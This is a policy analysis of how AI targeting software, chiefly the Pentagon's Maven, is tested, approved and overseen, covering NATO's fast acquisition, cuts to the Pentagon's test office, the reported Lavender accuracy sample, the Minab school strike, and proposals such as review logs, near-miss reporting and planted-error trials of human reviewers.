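Under the Department of Defense instruction, the largest traditional programmes may not go beyond a small first production run until the test director has reported to the defence secretary and Congress. This works for tanks because a factory needs years to build a thousand of them, whereas a software company can give a thousand people access in an afternoon.

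The faster routes move some of the testing behind first use:

- **Urgent needs.** Forces should receive the equipment in less than two years. The test strategy includes an assessment after deployment, which informs a decision on what to do with the equipment next.
- **The middle tier**, for rapid prototypes and rapid fielding. A programme needs a test strategy before it enters this route, but the tests are cut to fit a short timetable.
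- **Software.** The first usable version is due within a year of the money being committed, with new capabilities at least annually. A release may go ahead on an operational assessment, which gives a preliminary verdict, in place of a full operational test.

On the software route, the test agencies are also supposed to watch the developers' own tests, but only "as resources allow".

Early use is valuable evidence because no trial fully reproduces a headquarters at war. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, proposes collecting data from the first versions that forces use in operations. Such data can show that a screen is confusing or that reviewers are falling behind, but it is much worse at showing how many errors reviewers miss. Testers in a trial know which nominations are wrong because they planted them, whereas after a real strike nobody may ever learn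 that the target was a civilian's car.

NATO's purchase of Maven in 2025 shows how quickly a system can pass the gates. Defense Update's *NATO AI Modernization* reports that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to the final agreement, among the fastest in the alliance's history. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced on 14 April that the alliance's technology agency and Palantir had completed the deal on 25 March. The operational command was to start using the software within 30 days of the announcement, by the middle of May, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The parties did not disclose the price.

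The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reported that selected staff in Norway trained on the software in late August so that they could build it into the exercises they run. A headquarters would normally use exercises to find out whether its reviewers cope, but the people who direct them were learning the system about three months after its planned first use. Some time after the software was running at two headquarters, British Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

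American commands had used Maven for years before NATO bought it. Other staff may have been trained earlier, and NATO may have run tests that it hasn't published. But American experience transfers only partly to a multinational staff with different data and procedures, and no public document shows that, before it began using Maven, NATO measured how often its own reviewers caught errors.

The alliance has bought other command software differently. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* describes contracts with Anduril, Palantir and Athea for a new air command system. Each company installs its product in NATO's own environment for evaluation in realistic missions. The three companies submit final offers only after this evaluation, and NATO then picks one. If a company's users miss too many errors during the evaluation, it still has a reason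 to fix the screen because NATO hasn't yet chosen a winner.

### The test director's coverage and staff

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge whether new weapons work. The office's report for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, has no chapter on Maven. Maven is also missing from the office's list of completed reports and from its oversight list of 30 September 2025, which named 173 systems.

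The timing explains part of this, since the Pentagon ordered Maven to become a programme of record only in March 2026. A classified report or a test by one of the services could also exist. Still, the office's oversight list does include software close to targeting, such as TITAN (a targeting ground station that Palantir builds for the Army) and the system the Air Force uses to run air operations. A programme can qualify because of its cost or because Congress or the Pentagon is highly interested in it, and Maven surely attracts that interest.

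The DOT&E figures also show how often the evidence is limited. Of the 28 system evaluations the office published that year, seven were early fielding reports, which cover equipment that forces receive before operational testing is complete. The office lacked the data for a full assessment in ten of the 28. It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four of them (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years.

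The director's introduction to the report emphasises operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and calls surveys "often the only means" of evaluating them. That may be true of frustration, but there are other ways to evaluate missed errors. Surveys can fail to reveal these errors, because a reviewer who has missed ten wrong targets can honestly report that the work went smoothly.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, projecting savings of $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), has an appendix listing authorised civilian posts by unit, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites the same audit for a figure of 126 before the cuts, so the starting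 point is unclear. On either figure, the office had about half its earlier posts or fewer in January.

The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 over the same fiscal year. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. The office also closed two directorates, including one that handled emerging technologies, but set up new units for cyber and space.

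Staff also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid testing. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. Military Times notes that the audit identifies a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops unnoticed. However, such cases would be harder to find with fewer people looking.

While Congress was drafting the defence bill in 2025, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the bill would roll back testing requirements as the military sped up its use of AI. The act for fiscal 2026 nevertheless requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job. In a letter of 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting that requirement.

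A separate GAO audit in December 2025 had recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies and asking users for their views throughout, which could bring reviewers' needs into a programme early. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, but according to the lawmakers' letter it had acted on none of them by August.

Outsiders can no longer easily check whether Maven has since joined the oversight list. On 30 July the office removed the public links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, which has reposted the documents. Opening the current oversight list now requires a government access card. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure, though in mid-August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the old files on its website.

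### Lavender and the 90% sample

The best-known account of an acceptance check on targeting software comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. The article described an Israeli system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously and said the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

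According to this account, about two weeks into the fighting, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of those people and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. The army then approved wide use of the lists without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence each time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

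The Israeli military denied this, stating that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and describing the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. No acceptance document is public, so outsiders cannot resolve the dispute. Officers could have skipped the independent examination even if the directives required it, but the two accounts still conflict over what the software did and what commanders allowed.

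The reported check is worth examining because other militaries could easily run one like it. +972 did not give the exact size of the sample. If it was 300 people and 270 of the identifications were right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.034

So the true figure is probably between about 87% and 93%. For 37,000 people, that means between 2,400 and 5,000 were wrongly marked, with a best estimate of 3,700. These figures count people the software marked, whether or not the army struck them. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not fix the test's flaws.

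The average doesn't show which people the software misidentified. The officers said that it sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 300 belonged to such groups and the software was wrong about 15 of them. If it was also wrong about 15 of the other 270, its overall accuracy would still be 90%, even though it was wrong about half the people in those groups.

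The margin of error is also valid only if the checkers were right. If they read the same phone records that had led to the software's mistakes, they may have confirmed some of those mistakes. The sample covered only whether people belonged to an armed group, not whether they were at home when the bomb fell or who was with them.

Most importantly, 90% is the share of the list that is correct before review. Suppose reviewers check only that the target is a man, and one in 20 of the wrongly marked people is a woman. The reviewers then catch 5% of the errors, and the share of targets that are wrong falls from 10% before review to about 9.5% after it. An official who approved the software because a person would look at each name would have relied on a check that removed very few errors.

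Testers could have used the sample to run the missing test. It would have contained about 30 people the checkers knew were wrongly marked. Testers could have hidden 29 of them in a queue of 290 names and asked a reviewer to work through it at the usual pace. If the reviewer had caught all 29, testers could have concluded with 95% confidence that the reviewer's miss rate was below 10%. At 20 seconds a name, the trial would have taken about 97 minutes.

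### Whether to wait

Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay can kill, because a rocket launcher that staff find an hour late may already have fired. It can also harm civilians if tired staff make more mistakes without the software than they would with it.

The claim that early release saves civilians depends on numbers that only a test can provide. Suppose the old process gets 4% of its strikes wrong, and the new software with its reviewers gets 2.3% wrong. Over 1,000 strikes, waiting would mean 17 more wrong strikes. But a faster tool may also lead to more strikes. If the headquarters carries out 3,000 in the same period, 69 are wrong, up from 40. A commander may have good reasons to want 3,000 strikes, but the lower error rate would not prove that early release saved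 civilians.

The argument for delaying acceptance is that the buyer has the most power before it. Under the US government's standard inspection clause for supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. Purchases of commercial software and services often have other terms, and a subscription gives the buyer another chance at each renewal. By then, however, the headquarters may have moved its data into the product and dropped the old procedure. Harper reported more than 100,000 users of Maven in September 2026, and Palantir presumably knows how hard it would be for the Pentagon to withdraw the system from all of them because of a poor reject button.

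Both arguments have merit, but the first is weaker against testing reviewers than against testing in general. Showing that one reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors takes about 98 hours of checking, so ten reviewers tested at the same time could all finish in two and a half working weeks. Even NATO's unusually fast purchase took six months, and the trial could run alongside the legal and security work.

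If forces can't spare those weeks, an official could release the software to one headquarters, for deliberate targeting only, and hold back part of the payment. The permission would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the reviewers had passed their trial. The urgent route already provides for an assessment after deployment, so this would mostly add a pass mark and an end date. Both need to be in the document the official signs on the first day, because few commanders will volunteer to give up the software after relying on it for three months.

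## What happens to the operator's role once the system is in use

Military staff have used Maven for years, and its developers have kept adding functions. In 2017 the Pentagon wanted software that would mark objects in drone video for tired analysts. By 2026 Maven could also recommend which weapon to use to destroy them. The public documents from those years give contract values, deadlines and the names of responsible offices, but they rarely describe what the operator has to judge.

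### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven was originally meant to reduce the mental burden on drone pilots, according to The Nation (2026). Cameron Stanley, who led the project for a time, recalled people staring at a screen for 16 hours a day. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," Stanley said in the March 2026 demonstration, as quoted by DefenseScoop. Analysts using the early software looked at the objects it had marked and decided whether the labels were right.

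Developers later added shared maps, target tracking and weapon recommendations. An analyst who confirms that a shape is a truck needs to know what trucks look like from above, but a staff officer who accepts a recommended weapon also needs to know what the blast would reach and why the software ranked other weapons lower. No public document appears to have restated the operator's duties when the software began to recommend weapons.

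It may not have been clear whose job that was. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split most of Maven between its AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images. Some duties went to the under secretary for intelligence and security. All three have said little about Maven since, according to DefenseScoop.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, initially for five combatant commands. A separate five-year contract with an Army laboratory gave every military department access. GovConWire lists "joint fires and targeting workflows" among the system's uses, so the government was openly buying it for targeting as well as video analysis. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the first contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing future demand. These announcements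 describe the system's functions and users, but any contract terms specifying what a reviewer must check are not public.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave the Pentagon until the end of September to make Maven a program of record. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Of the memo's almost two dozen directions, those that DefenseScoop describes move the system's administration and oversight from NGA to a program office in the AI office, transfer responsibility for authorising the system, and put all Maven contracts under an existing Army agreement. None of these defines the reviewer's job, though Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management".

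No public statement appears to confirm that the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported on 21 October that the Marine Corps had opened the system to all its commands. This shows that Maven was still spreading, but not that the paperwork was complete. A delay might not have breached the memo, because Feinberg allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if a task would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". The reported directions contain no similar provision for delaying delivery if reviewers can't keep up.

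That office has gained a great deal of control over Maven. Under Secretary Emil Michael (2026) told Congress in May that Hegseth had placed the Pentagon's AI office under Michael's leadership. If the memo's directions have taken effect, Michael's organisation now runs the programme office, authorises the system and can change the deadlines. This makes it clear whom Congress should question, but Michael's mandate is to get new technology developed and deployed, and slowing Maven down to protect the quality of reviews would work against that mandate.

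### Changes that bypass the requirement

A military can change the reviewers' job without changing its requirements document, by giving them more to review. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). It is unclear what "process" covers, and the higher figure is far above the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran. But if reviewers had to look at all 5,000, a staff that had ten minutes per target at 1,000 a day would have two. The increase came from language models, which the Pentagon's manual for operational tests does not cover.

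New functions that seem unrelated to targeting can still affect it. According to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A recommendation about which unit should strike depends partly on fuel, ammunition and working vehicles. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* found that much of the data needed for wider uses exists only in individual units, often in slides or the unit's own spreadsheets. If such a spreadsheet is a week out of date, Maven could recommend a gun that is under repair. The reviewer, whose job used to be checking the target, now also has to know when to doubt the supply data.

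*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. With one screen, a reviewer can see conflicting records side by side and needn't remember what another system showed. However, staff may lose an independent check. If two older systems kept separate records of a building, staff might have noticed a mistake in one by comparing it with the other. Once both feeds draw on the same record, they will match even when that record is wrong.

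The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, so at least half of them had used it for less than nine months. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. Many of the new users may never handle a target, and the Pentagon has not published a breakdown by role. A 2024 test of experienced analysts would be poor evidence of how well the new users who do handle targets catch errors.

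Units can also change the procedure. Stanley told the same conference that operational users take over the process and rebuild it to make it work better. This freedom is valuable because users are often the first to notice a bad screen, but it also lets them remove a pause that someone added for a reason. A unit might sort its queue of nominations by confidence score, highest first. Reviewers would get through more of them in the first hour, but the doubtful ones would arrive at the end of the shift.

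Sometimes a human makes the decision only because a rule about how to use the equipment requires it. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but that forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Maven is not known to have a fully autonomous mode. If a system linked to it had one, a commander could change the operator's role without any new code.

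A successful exercise can lead to smaller staffs. After 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000, a commander who asks for 15 extra reviewers has to explain why the exercise team managed without them. The exercise is good evidence that the smaller staff can produce targets quickly. But the extra reviewers would be there to catch errors, and the published comparison doesn't show how many errors either staff missed.

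### The revised targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The latest public edition appears to date from 2018. According to Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, the revision includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a fuller account of the Bloomberg report by Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator starts every action under the existing procedure, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps under a person's supervision.

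The effect on the operator depends on which actions the AI is allowed to start. If it points a second camera at a suspicious vehicle, the operator gets more evidence to review. If it also matches a weapon, estimates the harm to civilians and reserves an aircraft, the operator joins a process that is already well under way. In the older arrangement, the operator must approve a target before it goes further, so a target stops if the operator is too busy to act. When the operator only monitors the system, the target may continue through the process until someone objects. Both arrangements would satisfy a requirement that the operator be able to intervene, but an overloaded operator is much more likely to let a mistake through when monitoring.

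Wondrasek concludes that the new wording ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That goes beyond the quoted phrase, which doesn't mention firing. According to Amoussou, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. A Joint Chiefs of Staff representative said the revision resulted from several years' work and drew on operational lessons and advances in AI. Directive 3000.09 would still require senior approval for most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The operator's role is more likely to change in the earlier steps, where the directive gives the operator of stand-alone software little protection.

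The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) publicly describes some changes to the joint targeting manual. The service released revised targeting doctrine on 1 May, with updates from the joint manual that include 50 revised definitions and recent changes to dynamic targeting. The newsletter doesn't date that version of the manual, so it is unclear whether the updates come from the April revision. Its summary of the targeting doctrine doesn't mention AI, although its summary of a publication on weapons of mass destruction does.

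The same U.S. Air Force summary reports new requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm. These requirements could give reviewers a reason to slow down, but carrying them out takes staff. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, reports that Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of efforts to limit civilian harm and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". A duty can therefore remain in doctrine after a headquarters loses the specialists who performed it.

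### The war in Iran and the school in Minab

Official figures on the pace of strikes at the start of the war suggest why reviewers' time became such a concern. US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The first day's total was about three times the daily average over the 38 days of strikes that Stanley described.

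In deliberate targeting, staff can build and check files weeks or months before a strike, so a thousand strikes in a day doesn't mean they made a thousand checks that day. Many of the first day's targets probably came from such files. Early preparation gives reviewers more time, but the information can go out of date, and someone then has to check it again before the strike. At ten minutes each, rechecking 1,000 files would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 reviewers, which a military can plan for if it chooses when to start the war.

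In the war's early days, US forces struck a girls' school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. There has been much more argument about the strike than public evidence. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* reported in March that Admiral Cooper was making broader claims about AI at the time. He said that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

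| Question | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did US forces hit the school? | Yes. NOTUS describes a mistaken US strike, and a preliminary Pentagon report found the United States responsible, according to Newswav. |
| Why did they hit it? | The school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. |
| Did a person check and approve it? | Officials say that people make all the final decisions. No published finding appears to describe the check on this target. |
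| Did AI nominate or rank it? | Not established. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped "orchestrate" 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, but that doesn't connect it to the school. |

If Cooper's statement held for this strike, someone approved the school as a target, so the strike is evidence about the human check whether or not AI was involved. Even a reviewer with plenty of time could have approved the target if the only record on the screen listed it as a military facility.

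The right remedy depends on where the check failed. If the file was old and nobody had newer information, staff needed to collect some before the strike. If a recent image showed a school but was stored elsewhere, the screen should have shown it beside the file. If the reviewer saw the image and approved anyway, the problem was training, pressure or judgement. AI might have helped by comparing old labels with new images and flagging buildings whose use seemed to have changed. An investigator would have to know what the reviewer saw to determine which remedy was needed.

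When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. AI may have played no part in those strikes. But if a military can't establish whether its software contributed to a strike, it can't learn whether the software's errors are getting past its reviewers.

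### Approval and control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives with no power to pass legislation. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute, the Carnegie Endowment and a university ethics centre. The list included no Pentagon official or supplier who might have described how reviewers work in practice.

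Human Rights Watch, one of the witnesses' organisations, had made a legal version of the argument in June. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that AI can drive attacks at a speed and scale that make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a commander under fire can argue that a longer check was not feasible. But Human Rights Watch contends that a military cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure itself. This distinction seems sound for a planned strike on a fixed building. It is harder to apply to a mobile rocket launcher, because the enemy also affects how much time the crew has.

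Before the hearing, an official told NOTUS that the Pentagon's position is that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. In the spring, Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). Under this position, nobody in uniform can blame the software, but the witnesses worried about whether the person who is blamed can prevent the mistake.

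Even without AI, having a person responsible for a decision does not guarantee good judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He recalls authorising the attack, learning that the platoon had engaged the wrong location, and immediately accepting responsibility. Two Rangers were wounded, although the chain of command worked as the Pentagon official described.

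Ramos opposes handing lethal decisions to machines but thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have led to a better outcome that day. That is an argument for building software that challenges the officer's conclusion as well as supporting it. A headquarters reviewer faces a similar danger when five sources agree because they all repeat the same old report.

Several commentators with military sympathies think the critics exaggerate. Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours using AI in selecting targets because it can examine huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, though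 AI had "redefined how human judgment functions".

Maven isn't known to have fired anything by itself, and slower human targeting also kills civilians. But Deptula's distinction between software that supports an officer and software that controls one is hard to apply in a headquarters where the officer has ten seconds for each nomination and can rarely do more than accept the software's list. Telling the two apart requires measurements of the reviewers' work, and none are public for Maven.

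### What could restore the role

Logs, incident reports, retesting and limits on tempo could help after a system is in use, but the public rules for stand-alone targeting software require very little of this.

| Measure | Required today? | What the public rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each review | Partly. Security rules generally require systems to record what users do. | What evidence was on the screen, how long the reviewer looked at it, and why they agreed |
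| Incident reports | Partly. Personnel must report possible violations of the law of war. | Errors that a reviewer caught, or that did not lead to a strike |
| Retesting after updates | For weapon systems, under Directive 3000.09. | A repeat trial of the people who review nominations |
| Limits on tempo | No numerical limit. Attackers must take feasible precautions. | A maximum number of nominations per reviewer |

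The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires technology that relevant personnel can audit, but again only for weapon systems. Classified instructions or contracts may add requirements for Maven.

A useful log would follow a target beyond Maven. When a headquarters passes an order by radio, the software's record may end before the strike takes place. If each nomination had a number that stayed with the order and appeared in the strike report, investigators could trace a destroyed building back to the nomination on the reviewer's screen. They could at least establish whether AI had been involved, which the department couldn't do for Iraq.

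Incident reports would be most useful if they covered near misses. Suppose a reviewer in one command notices that a building labelled as a barracks has a playground, and rejects the target. Another command may use the same record the next morning. A shared report could correct the record for both before anyone is hurt. It could also show that an update had started to produce a new kind of error. Reviewers would need to know that reporting a near miss won't count against them, especially when they nearly approved the target.

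The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS. The bill has not become law, and because its reporting requirement is written for autonomous weapons, it may not cover a tool that nominates targets for a person to approve.

Retesting needs a clear trigger, because few programme offices can repeat a long trial after every update. The office could record the conditions under which reviewers passed their last trial, such as ten reviewers, 600 nominations a day and a particular version of the software. It would then need a new trial if the workload rose by a fifth, the system gained a new kind of model or a new group of users took over, but not after ordinary repairs. Under this rule, adding the language models that raised Maven's capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would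 have required a new trial, even if nobody had thought the requirement needed changing.

The Pentagon may struggle to carry out such tests. A Royal Australian Air Force reading guide on the Iran campaign cites experts who warn that the department lacks the workforce, infrastructure and processes to verify rapidly changing AI independently. Commands could do part of the work by running planted errors through a training copy of the software. Six errors a day for ten days would give a headquarters 60, enough for a fairly demanding test of its reviewers as a group. A training copy is much safer than the live system, where a planted target might end up in a real order.

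The results could also determine how fast nominations reach reviewers. A fixed cap is simple, but it may be too low on a quiet day and too high for an exhausted shift. A headquarters could instead send fewer nominations when reviewers start to miss planted errors, and more once rest or extra staff have restored their performance. Commanders would still need an exception for urgent threats, but they should have to record each use of it, because using it every day would effectively remove the limit.

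According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the guidelines in the House defence bill would cover software that only makes recommendations, so guidelines like these could include all four measures. Units don't have to wait for Congress. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, has published five draft procedures for units to adapt until formal doctrine exists. A US headquarters could similarly order its staff to recheck old files before a strike and to report near misses. Its commander could start both with the current version of Maven, although the next commander could cancel them.
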